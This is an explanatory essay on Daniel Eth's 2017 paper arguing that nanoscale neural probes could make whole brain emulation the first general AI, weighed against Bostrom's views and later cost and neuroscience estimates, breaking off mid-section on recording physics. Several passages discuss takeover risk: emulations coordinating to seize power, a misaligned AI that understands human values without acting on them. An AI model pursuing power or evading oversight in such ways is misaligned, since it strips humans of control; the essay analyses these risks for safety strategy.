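# Daniel Eth's 2017 paper on nanoscale neural probes and the routes to general AI

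## The paper and the three routes to general AI

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is software at least as capable as a human being in most or all kinds of thinking. There are several possible routes to it, some of which draw on the human brain, though most writers on the subject assume it will come from ordinary AI research. Daniel Eth compared three routes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an eight-page paper in the journal *Informatica* (volume 41, pages 463–470). Eth was then in the Department of Applied Physics at Yale University. Much of the paper concerns nanotechnology, which he says people working on AI safety had mostly neglected.

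Eth argues that a software copy of a particular person's brain would be the safest kind of general AI to arrive first, and that nanoscale neural probes would make it more likely to arrive first. These probes are hypothetical devices, with parts of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, that would record electrical and chemical activity from inside a living brain. Eth envisions probes that could monitor every neuron in a large circuit at once and follow many different chemical signals at each. He leaves open what they would be made of, which could be conventional chip circuitry, folded DNA, or something unlike any existing technology.

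In a 2018 forum post announcing the paper, Eth describes it as largely building on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eth takes his three routes from Bostrom, along with the view that one of them is especially dangerous, but he disagrees with Bostrom about what to do about it.

### The three routes

On the de novo route, people devise or train algorithms without copying the brain. Eth's examples are AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an ideal agent that would need a physically impossible amount of computing power, and an extension of existing machine learning. The large language models of 2026 also belong on this route, because their makers trained them on text instead of building them from brain scans.

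Neuromorphic AI borrows some principles of the human brain without copying any one brain. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for brain-like computer chips.) Bostrom described how such an AI might be built in a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Scientists already know that the brain is a neural network, that it learns through reinforcement, and that it handles perception in a hierarchy. If they found a few more principles like these, a programmer might cobble together a working general AI from them without getting the biological details right or fully understanding why it worked.

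Whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. In Bostrom's version, technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then maps the connections between the neurons. Programmers combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Eth doubts that scanning a dead brain, as this procedure does, would be enough.

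These categories have no sharp boundaries. Eth says that a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a specific person's, would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. A reader suggested another way to copy a person, by attaching an artificial extension to the living brain and letting it gradually take over the brain's work. Eth replied that without a detailed understanding of how the brain processes information, the result might be intelligent but behave quite unlike the original person, in which case it might be better to think of it as neuromorphic AI. An emulation therefore has to be faithful to a person, and a project that aims for one but falls short could produce something else.

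The border with de novo AI is no sharper. Machine learning already uses artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning, both of which appear on Bostrom's list of things known about the brain. Eth still classes machine learning as de novo AI. This seems sensible, since its progress depends far more on programmers and computers than on brain research, but it means that "without copying the brain" is a matter of degree.

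Bostrom's article covers two more possibilities that Eth leaves aside. One is brute force, such as using genetic algorithms on enormous computers to evolve a general AI. The other is to raise human intelligence biologically before building one, which Bostrom called perhaps the most attractive path.

### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Which route comes first matters even if people eventually take all of them. The reasoning goes back to Bostrom (2002), who introduced the idea of differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. A ban on a profitable technology is very hard to enforce, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can affect how fast different technologies advance, and sometimes the order in which they appear. Bostrom therefore argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those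 that reduce the danger from other technologies. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons.

Funding decisions can affect when a technology arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then, all of which can matter even if somebody will eventually build it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom addressed the objection that a feasible technology will be built whatever any one funder decides, and he was willing to suppose that every important capability will arrive sooner or later. *Differential technological development*, a short online introduction to the idea, quotes the passage at length.

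The idea has since spread well beyond AI. *Differential technology development*, a later working paper in Oxford University's archive, presents it as a general principle of responsible innovation and cites low-emission energy as a precedent. Governments promoted that safer substitute instead of only restricting the harmful original. The Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop on neurotechnology and brain emulation, held in Berkeley, applied the principle to the question Eth had raised. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could speed up emulation enough to matter, given that many people had come to expect general AI soon.

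Bostrom briefly raised an early form of Eth's thesis in *Existential Risks*, fifteen years before Eth developed it into a paper. Bostrom wrote that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence, with one main possible exception. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading people (that is, by emulating their brains), the order might matter, because "Nanotechnology would greatly facilitate uploading."

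### The position Eth answers

By 2014 Bostrom had become wary of promoting emulation, mainly because of neuromorphic AI. He thought it the least safe of the three routes, since its builders could succeed by copying without understanding what they copied. Such an AI would also lack the human values that a faithful copy of a decent person would keep.

Research towards emulation is also research into how the brain works. Bostrom expected emulation to improve by stages, with cruder emulations that had distorted and only roughly human minds probably coming before a faithful copy of a person. Even before those cruder emulations, he wrote in The Conversation, the efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI." A funder who backed emulation as the safest kind of general AI might therefore end up with the most dangerous kind, so promoting de novo AI might be wiser even if emulation, considered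 alone, were safer.

Bostrom also worried that a world that reached emulation first would still face a second transition, to de novo AI, which would ultimately be the more powerful technology. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's point-by-point summary of the relevant part of his book, reports his conclusion that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both is unclear. According to the same summary, promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic that humans will learn to control advanced AI, worries less about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at around the same time.

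Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three routes and calls Bostrom's advice reasonable as a general rule. But he objects to treating emulation research as a single unit, because it consists of several technologies that may not all help neuromorphic AI to the same extent. If one of them is essential to emulation but optional for neuromorphic AI, a funder could support that one and not the others.

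Eth considers speeding up emulation good only if it makes emulation more likely to come first and de novo AI less likely to, without raising the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first. Speeding up emulation would fail this test if it lowered the chance of de novo AI coming first but raised the chance for both emulation and neuromorphic AI.

### Where the probes come in

Eth had chosen his candidate several years earlier. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether anyone would achieve emulation by 2063. (They submitted it in July 2013, and Eth cites it under that year.) They listed four technologies that emulation requires: a scanner good enough to capture the brain, a method for turning the scan data into a working model, a computer powerful enough to run the model, and a virtual body and environment.

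They were most uncertain about whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive, and about the development of tiny probes that could gather neural data in vivo (in a living organism). From these two uncertainties they drew up four scenarios, and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

That was a forecast, and a fairly hopeful one. The 2017 paper puts the same observation to a different use. If the probes are what emulation is waiting for, then they are also the place where extra money or effort might change the order of arrival. Eth's argument runs as follows:

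1. Of the three kinds of general AI, emulation is the safest to get first, even though de novo AI would probably follow it.
2. Emulation probably requires nanoscale probes that work inside a living brain, and neuromorphic AI probably does not.
3. So better probes would shift the odds towards emulation.

Neuromorphic AI might still gain a lot from probes even if it can do without them, just as a cyclist who can get up a hill without a motor would get up it much faster with one. To reach his conclusion, Eth therefore needs a further premise about how much the probes would speed up each route and how close together the routes are to begin with.

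Eth argues that nanoscale neural probes favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI over de novo AI. The main objection is that probes might bring neuromorphic AI first. Eth concedes early in the paper that the pursuit of emulation might have this "particularly unfortunate outcome". His reply depends on the expected gaps in time between the arrivals of the three technologies.

### The five trends

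The second and third steps are based on a map of five technological trends, with arrows showing which trends help which others. Eth admits that the map is simplified and that most of what he infers from it is uncertain.

| Trend | Routes that need it directly | What else it helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | De novo AI | Chip design, nanotechnology, neuroscience |
| Computing hardware | All three | AI research, nanotechnology, neuroscience, and the design of further hardware |
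| Nanotechnology research | None | Hardware and probes |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Emulation | Neuroscience, and through it neuromorphic AI |
| Neuroscience | Neuromorphic AI and emulation | The design of probes |

"AI research" here means only software work that brings de novo AI closer, whether or not the researchers have that goal in mind. Enough of this work, together with enough hardware, would be necessary and sufficient for de novo AI. Neuromorphic AI needs hardware and neuroscience, and emulation needs both of these plus the probes.

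In this scheme, the probes are the biggest difference between the two brain-based routes. The routes also differ, to a lesser degree, in what they need from the trends they share. Emulation would presumably take more computing power because it has to simulate so much detail. It would also require thorough knowledge of the brain's details, whereas neuromorphic AI depends more on understanding general principles. A neuroscientist who explained how the cortex learns but couldn't describe any individual cortex would help neuromorphic AI more than emulation.

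Speeding up the other trends is a poor way to make emulation arrive first. Better hardware helps every route. It might favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, because emulation needs more computing power, but Eth also worries that very abundant computing would let people build a general AI by brute force without understanding it, or make the first general AIs suddenly very powerful or very numerous. Progress in neuroscience helps both brain-based routes, and Eth thinks it may be bad if the probes lag far behind it. He therefore calls the probes a safeguard technology, meaning one whose faster progress makes a related risky technology safer. In his scheme, their relationship to neuroscience is roughly that of AI safety research to AI research.

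Funding nanotechnology in general would be less selective than funding the probes, because nanotechnology contributes to both probes and computer chips. Eth expects materials such as carbon nanotubes to take over in chips as silicon reaches its limits, so part of the money would help de novo AI. Funding probes would avoid most of that effect, but it could still help neuromorphic AI by advancing neuroscience. Eth expects probes to scan living brains at a resolution finer than a single cell and to help reveal the architecture and function of neural circuits, which builders of neuromorphic AI would want to understand.

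## Why Eth wants brain emulation to come first

Better probes are worth promoting only if emulation is the safest kind of general AI to develop first. Eth thinks it is, partly because an emulation would already have human values and partly because emulated people could help with the more dangerous AI that came next.

### The J-curve

Eth plots expected safety against likeness to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Emulation is the most brain-like route and has the highest expected safety. Neuromorphic AI is less brain-like and has the lowest, while de novo AI is the least brain-like and falls between the two in safety.

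He gets this shape by adding two effects. First, brain-like systems are messy, which makes them harder to align with whatever values their makers choose. Bostrom gave a related reason in The Conversation, where he compared building AI from first principles to working out exam answers yourself, and building neuromorphic AI to copying a classmate's. Second, a close enough copy of a brain brings compassion and other human values with it.

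Expected safety can be written as *S(x) = S₀ − mx + v(x)*, where *x* is the AI's likeness to a brain (from 0 to 1), *S₀* is the safety of an AI quite unlike a brain, *m* is the safety lost to messiness at full likeness, and *v(x)* is the benefit of inherited values. The curve dips because Eth thinks an AI inherits human values only when it is already a close copy of a brain. If the benefit grew in proportion to likeness, the graph would be a straight line. Whether emulation is safer than de novo AI is a separate judgement, which depends on whether *v(1)* is greater than *m*. Eth has no data for either judgement, so the curve illustrates his argument without adding evidence for it.

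It matters a great deal how late emulations acquire human values. The crude early emulations Bostrom expected might still be in the dip. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he also thought copying someone's values might take higher fidelity than making an agent that can do useful work. If so, a company could have emulations to sell well before it could make them safe.

The left end of the curve also looks different now. Bostrom preferred de novo AI whose makers could prove theorems about how it would behave. Large language models don't fit this description, because their developers understand only part of what goes on inside them. Bostrom disliked brute-force methods because they could succeed without full understanding, and much the same objection applies to these models. De novo AI has therefore lost some of the predictability that was supposed to make it safer than neuromorphic AI.

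### One dangerous transition or two

Eth reads Bostrom as leaning towards de novo AI first, because starting with emulation could lead to a second transition, from emulation to de novo AI. The brain's architecture limits how far anyone could improve an emulation, so people would still have a reason to build de novo AI afterwards. A world that starts with de novo AI may build emulations later, but by then it has already been through the dangerous transition.

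Eth sees some merit in this, and even expects the second transition to be much riskier than the first. But he thinks emulated people would make it less risky than it would otherwise be. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to de novo AI, *e* the risk from emulation, and *d′* the risk from de novo AI once emulations exist. Emulation first is safer if

*1 − (1 − e)(1 − d′) < d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 30% and *e* is 5%. Emulated people would then have to get the risk of the second transition below about 26%, which is a modest requirement. If *e* is 15%, they would have to get it below about 18%.

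Eth thinks *e* is small for several reasons. A well-built emulation would be generally safe even without much safety research, and since brains tolerate small disturbances, minor errors in the copy might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. A bad emulation would also be easier to stop, because the brain's messiness would limit how fast the emulation could improve itself. Finally, the world already had 7 billion beings with human-level intelligence, and none had taken it over.

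This last comparison is weak, because nobody can copy those 7 billion people. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World*, a guest post on the magazine's former blog network, points out that copying and faster hardware could turn one upload into a vast population of fast thinkers. Bostrom was also unsure that emulation would bring a slower takeoff. He thought a slower one might allow better control but would make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered bad.

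In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says scientists would very probably emulate a roundworm before a human, so society would get some warning. But it also says digital people would not age or die, and their values could stay in charge for a very long time, at worst under a stable totalitarian government.

For the second transition, Eth hopes that society would upload unusually intelligent and ethical people. He guesses that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than they are than would want to upload someone much less ethical, particularly while the technology was new and the public was arguing about whom to choose. These emulations could think fast and modify themselves, although each modification would risk changing their values. A well-coordinated group from many cultures might approximate what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called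 coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

Emulated people could also help train de novo AI. Some researchers had proposed that an AI learn human values by watching people and getting feedback from them, and fast emulations could supply far more feedback in a given time. Others wanted to connect AI to the human nervous system, with people supplying the wishes and the AI carrying them out. Eth thinks this would be easier with a virtual brain, which might also be fast enough to keep up with the AI.

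Eth argues that if such a team could not build a safe de novo AI, biological humans would be even less likely to. That seems right for a team that can take its time. But emulated researchers could speed up dangerous work as well as safety work, and some of them might work for a less careful rival.

Some of Bostrom's arguments support Eth's view. He thought a second transition, from emulation to AI, should be less explosive because emulations would already be numerous and fast. An AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference.

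Emulation could be followed by neuromorphic AI before de novo AI arrives. Eth admits that emulations might make neuromorphic AI easier to build. He hopes that smart emulations would avoid building it, and that waiting for de novo AI would be less of a sacrifice with fast minds to use the time.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Eth takes his most detailed picture of a world with emulations from *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson describes a period when renting an emulation costs less than hiring a person for the same work. Employers keep copying the most profitable workers until emulations do almost all the work people used to do.

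Much of this supports Eth's case. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more rational, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. He also sees at least weak evidence that they would be better coordinated, more law-abiding and more focused on preparing for disasters. Workers like this should be less likely to make mistakes when aligning an AI, and better able to stop others from building an unsafe one.

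But employers would choose emulations for profit, and Eth concedes that this would probably outweigh any early preference for emulating ethical people. The emulation economy Hanson describes is also far more competitive than today's, so firms might race towards de novo AI and treat safeguards as too expensive.

Selection for profit could produce emulations that don't mind being deleted. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes the large economic gains from such workers. An employer could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, run copies from that point, and later delete them without their objecting. A group of such emulations could also coordinate where legal contracts are unavailable, for example in politics. Eth wants this kind of coordination to prevent unsafe AI, but it would be just as useful for seizing power.

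Hanson's scenario also requires emulation to become cheaper than human labour, and the economy to adjust, before anyone builds de novo or neuromorphic AI. Eth leaves open whether this would happen, but says many emulations would be more competent than most people either way.

### How fast an emulation could think

Several of Eth's reasons depend on how fast emulations could think. He cites Hanson's estimate that they might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological humans, and sometimes 1,000,000 times faster or more. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated researcher would do a century of thinking in about five weeks.

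In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), LessWrong user djbinder gives a far lower limit of about five times human speed. Djbinder worked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices, including the detailed computing estimates.

djbinder starts with a model from the State of Brain Emulation report of 2025. It has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a computer updates all of them 10,000 times per simulated second. This takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second, 98% of them for the synapses. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can manage about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of the relevant kind, so the job would need roughly 200,000 chips.

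Most of that work is wasted, because cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second. A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. With this change and less precise arithmetic, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, even after djbinder adds the long-term learning that the original model left out.

Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The chips have to store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones, and each H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Deleting the weakest synapses would save space, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work without them. At $2 per chip per hour, djbinder gets these costs for one emulation at human speed:

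| Case | Memory needed | H100-equivalent chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses deleted | About 3.5 million gigabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate deletion | About 2 million gigabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive deletion | About 1 million gigabytes | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The speed limit exists because all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next. One step covers 100 microseconds of brain time. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to compute a step. At five times human speed, 20 microseconds are available, which leaves about 9 for the chips to communicate. At ten times, only 10 are available, so the chips cannot finish the computation. At 100 times, there is one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, and at Hanson's 1,000 times there would be only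 0.1 microseconds.

This is an estimate for one kind of model on roughly current hardware. Using more chips with fewer neurons on each could run the model somewhat faster, at a higher price, and future chips may be much better. A simpler model could need less computing power. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* cites estimates of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the human brain, which is within reach of one high-end graphics processor from 2023.

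Eth can't easily rely on the lower estimates of the computing power emulation needs, though. He says emulation requires nanoscale probes because so much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses. Including more of that detail makes a simulation slower and requires more computing power. He could answer that scientists need the detail to learn how the brain works, and can then find a shortcut that reproduces the results. djbinder considers one such shortcut, training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. It might work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but djbinder is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over months or years.

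If djbinder is even roughly right, emulation would lack most of the benefits Eth hoped to get from speed. An hour of an emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, against about $200 for a senior professional, so anyone who wanted more human feedback would hire more humans. Hanson's economy wouldn't get started at those prices either, which would at least remove the fierce competition that worried Eth. djbinder estimates that 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 100 people. A hundred very carefully chosen people could still be useful, but they would fall far short of a civilisation of fast thinkers guiding the second transition.

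### Human values and language models

Eth calls the task of aligning de novo AI Herculean and identifies two problems. Its makers would have to learn how to give it any chosen values, and to specify human values in a way it could understand. On the second problem, he asks, "How do you explicitly specify values such as fairness or happiness?"

The second problem now looks much easier. Language models learn from human writing how people use words like "fairness", including in difficult cases, so developers can explain what they want in ordinary English. Anthropic did this in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), a training document that explains why its Claude models should act in certain ways. djbinder argues that language models already contain "a rich model of human values and moral reasoning". Researchers would therefore gain little from studying an emulation as a working example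 of human values, especially since making one would kill the person being emulated and they can interview living people instead.

Language models don't fit the J-curve well. Eth assumed that an AI would inherit human values by closely resembling a human brain, but a language model can learn a good deal about those values from text without being much like a brain.

However, a system can understand human values without acting on them, just as a con artist may understand honesty. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other ethical principles because current models may have flawed values. Eth's first problem is therefore still unsolved. A faithful emulation of a decent person would have an advantage here because it would care about human values as well as understand them.

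### Whether to trust an emulation

In considering how faithful an emulation would be, djbinder separates how neurons respond from moment to moment from the slower rules by which they change and learn. The moment-to-moment responses seem robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This fits Eth's claim that brains tolerate small errors. But the learning rules look much more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, lack of sleep impairs memory, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first, then drift away from the original person and could end up "effectively drunk or insane," as djbinder puts it.

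Scientists are also short of the measurements that would help them avoid this. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a shortage of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

Even a perfect copy of a human brain might not be trustworthy. 80,000 Hours notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not survive in an alien digital environment. djbinder shares the concern about the environment, and adds that making an emulation much smarter would change it far more than any drug changes a person. AI companies can also see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into testing the language model.

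Some of these problems are less serious than they sound. Antidepressants change how the brain works, yet millions of people take them and remain decent and recognisably themselves, so an imperfect copy need not be dangerous. Researchers could also, in principle, record everything inside an emulation. 80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI because people have so much experience with human minds. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research because partial progress could speed up other AI, grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful.

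Researchers could also test an emulation before relying on it by comparing it with what friends and colleagues knew of the original person, and they could restore an earlier saved state if it began to drift. But slow changes take time to show up. At five times human speed, observing one year of an emulation's life would take more than ten weeks and, at djbinder's central price, cost about $70 million.

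## Whether brain emulation needs probes inside the living brain

Even if brain emulation is the best kind of general AI to develop first, better probes will bring it about sooner only if its builders need them. Eth thinks they probably do, because a scan of a dead brain shows its structure but not its activity, and no existing tool records that activity in enough detail.

### Eth's case for probes

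Eth argues that scientists will have to study what happens inside synapses, in a living brain and on a large scale, to build a faithful model. None of the tools he considers can do this. An electron microscope can show individual synapses, but only in dead tissue. MRI works on living people, but it is far too coarse, and the skull may limit how much it can improve. A patch clamp, a fine glass tube that seals onto a cell, can monitor a few signals in one neuron or a small group, but it can't cover a large circuit or follow many chemicals at once.

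Eth wants this much detail because so much happens below the level of the whole cell. Scientists used to picture neurons as simple nodes that sent electrical spikes to each other across passive synapses. He lists several discoveries that complicated the picture:

- Neurons come in many types, and they compute within their branches as well as their cell bodies.
- Synapses are also diverse, and they process signals as well as passing them on.
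- Neurons use around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators, which adjust how other neurons behave.
- Neurons can affect each other without a synapse, through local electric fields or chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid.
- Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, can influence the signals between neurons.

Most of this surprised scientists, and Eth expects more surprises. The subcellular scale is the nanoscale, so he concludes that scientists will need nanotechnology to study it. Cells in a dish can behave quite differently from cells in a body, so the instruments would have to work inside a living body.

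Eth's figure of ten glia for every neuron is wrong. *Human astrocytes*, a review of one type of glial cell, gives a ratio of about one to one for the whole human brain and 1.4 to one for the cortex. A newer count, *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, found 1.5 glia per neuron in the human samples and 0.4 in the mouse ones. The error has little effect on Eth's argument, which depends on what glia do and not on how many there are. What they do is still unsettled, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list glia among the features whose importance for emulation is poorly understood.

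### The 2008 roadmap

Eth is arguing against *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its plan starts with scanning a preserved brain, in the way Bostrom later described. Separate experiments, such as tests on neurons in a dish, would show how the parts behave. Scientists would combine the scan and the experimental results in a model, use the model to choose further experiments, and repeat until the model was good enough. Eth is very doubtful that this would ever supply enough detail.

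Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next. Nobody would have to understand how these produce intelligence. The model could also leave out a lot of detail, just as a program that emulates an old computer reproduces what the processor does to the bits in memory without simulating the electronics. Brains are also noisy, so if a model's errors were smaller than the noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from what the original brain might have done.

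Beyond showing that a lot happens inside cells, Eth needs to establish two claims. The first is that these processes make a difference that a simpler rule would miss. The second is that scientists can find this out only with nanoscale instruments in a living brain. His list of discoveries makes the first claim plausible for some processes but gives much less support to the second.

The database and the rules also require different kinds of research. The database records which of one person's neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The rules describe how neurons of each type compute and change. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder makes the same division and suggests that most differences between people are in the wiring. If so, scientists might be able to work out most of the rules once, for everybody.

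If emulation needs probes only to discover the rules, they don't have to go into the person being copied. Scientists could use them on a sample of neurons in laboratory animals, then scan the person's preserved brain with microscopes. This is compatible with Eth's paper, in which he says only that destructive scanning is not enough by itself.

### Reading one person's wiring

The brain's wiring would be very hard to map while the brain is alive. djbinder estimates that microscopes need a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres to pick out synapses, but the best light microscopes for living brains resolve about 1,000 nanometres and image only a millimetre deep. djbinder also estimates that describing all of a person's synapses would take about 2 million gigabytes, and knows of no channel that could carry that much data out of a living brain without damaging it.

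Dead tissue is easier to map because it can sit under a microscope for years. Scientists have now mapped the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of several adult fruit flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping of mammal brains is far behind. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In a similar piece of human cortex, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

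Estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly, though. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. AI can do much of the checking, and new protein labels make neurons easier to trace by giving them distinct colours.

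The other reason is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the preserved tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue up to about twenty times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that once required an electron microscope. With antibody labels, it can also show which receptor proteins a synapse contains, while an electron microscope shows the synapse's shape but not its receptor proteins. Antibodies can label four to six kinds of protein in the expanded tissue at a time, and up to 20 over several rounds of staining.

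Eth's assumption that destructive scanning reveals only structure weakens his case. A stained brain also holds a good deal of evidence about how its synapses work, although it shows them at only one moment.

One microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain with the leading method, which took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Faster optics could cut this to 16,000 years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined those optics with the necessary resolution. These are problems of money and engineering that probes would not solve.

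### What the wiring leaves out

Some experiments suggest that wiring can reveal a lot about behaviour. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly brain from its connectome of about 140,000 neurons. They sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each neuron's firing rate depended on its inputs, the strength of its connections, and whether each connection excited or inhibited it. According to Schons, the results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming.

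This favours the 2008 roadmap, since the model worked well with very simple neurons once the wiring was right. But most of the model brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the virtual fly couldn't fly, socialise or learn. The researchers also needed recordings from living flies to know that the model was right.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a harder case for the roadmap, because nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it even though it has only about 300 neurons and scientists have had its connectome since 1986. In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural signals. They genetically altered worms so that light could switch on chosen neurons, then used a fluorescent indicator to watch activity in the rest of the head. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and that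 the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason was that neurons also signal outside synapses by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, some of which act within seconds.

Eth expected this kind of surprise, and a connectome alone would not have revealed it. Worms may be an extreme case, since most of their neurons are not thought to fire spikes and they use more than 300 neuropeptides. But human brains use neuropeptides too, so the problem may remain in larger animals.

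The experiment gives more support to Eth's case for in vivo measurements than to his case for new nanotechnology. Randi and colleagues used microscopes, light and altered genes, and they stimulated neurons as well as recording them. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often can't determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Scientists have to stimulate neurons and see what changes. Eth's probes would only record, so they might leave this problem unsolved however many neurons they covered.

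Zanichelli and colleagues would start with worms, flies and young zebrafish, recording and stimulating as many neurons as possible and then mapping the same animals' wiring and molecules. They hope this will teach them to predict what a neuron does from how it looks in a stained scan. Scientists could then apply this method to mammals, where complete recordings aren't feasible. If this works, emulation would need in vivo data mainly from small animals, but nobody has shown that rules learned from a fly would apply to a person.

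### What counts as a probe

Readers of Eth's 2018 forum post asked him about similar points. When one asked what the probes would be, he suggested nanoparticles, or perhaps nanorobots, that would map the brain's activity from inside.

Another commenter argued that scientists were already developing something like this without nanotechnology, which was "rarely the most practical way to probe very small things." For example, chemists had been working out the structure of molecules since the 19th century, and biologists now had electron microscopes, fluorescent labels and genetic sequencing. Eth replied that anything with nanoscale working parts is nanotechnology, including much of biotechnology. He expected non-biological nanotechnology to become more useful over the coming decades, but admitted that biotechnology might stay ahead.

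Biotechnology has advanced since then. For one earlier tool, scientists implanted engineered cells in an animal's brain, and the cells lit up in response to dopamine or norepinephrine, two of the brain's chemical signals. According to *GPCR-Based Dopamine Sensors*, a guide to such tools, these cells could locate a signal to within about a tenth of a millimetre and took around five seconds to respond. Inflammation made the cells hard to use for more than a week. Scientists can now get brain cells to make the sensor themselves. It is a protein that glows when the chemical binds to it. *Next-generation multicolor indicators for in vivo imaging of norepinephrine* reports that these proteins show norepinephrine release directly, with high precision in space and time.

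A sensor protein is a few nanometres across, so by Eth's definition it is a nanoscale probe. This makes his claim that emulation needs nanoscale probes easier to accept but much less interesting, because it then means little more than that emulation needs molecular measurements from living brains, which neuroscientists already make. His more ambitious probes would still be useful, because the sensors developed so far detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators. Reading these sensors also requires a microscope, and light doesn't travel far through brain tissue.

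The reader who proposed copying a person gradually, through an artificial extension to the brain, hoped to avoid detailed scans altogether. The proposal assumes that the cortex uses variations on one basic algorithm, which engineers could reproduce without the biological detail. The reader thought it was becoming feasible to make enough connections. The bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves has around 100 million, and a US military research programme was aiming for a device with a million electrodes.

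Eth thought the reader's proposed extension would be vastly harder than ordinary emulation. He argued that connecting it would probably take nanotechnology anyway, that the ethical and regulatory obstacles would be immense, and that engineers would still need probe experiments to learn what to reproduce. The argument about probe experiments partly assumes what he is trying to prove. If the cortex runs one fairly simple algorithm, scientists might find it without tracking every chemical. But whether it does is very uncertain, and the proposal would still need a separate way to handle the rest of the brain.

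### Heat, space and bandwidth

Physics limits what even very good probes could do. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues worked out what it would take to record all 75 million neurons in a mouse brain at once, a thousand times a second. Eth cites their paper among several sources of ideas for mapping brain activity with nanotechnology.

Recording one bit per neuron in each sample, to show whether it fired, would produce about 100 billion bits a second. Devices in the brain would also give off heat. The authors assumed that brain tissue can stand about 2 °C of warming for some hours, which would limit the devices to roughly 40 milliwatts across the whole mouse brain. They also assumed that the devices should take up no more than 1% of the brain's volume.

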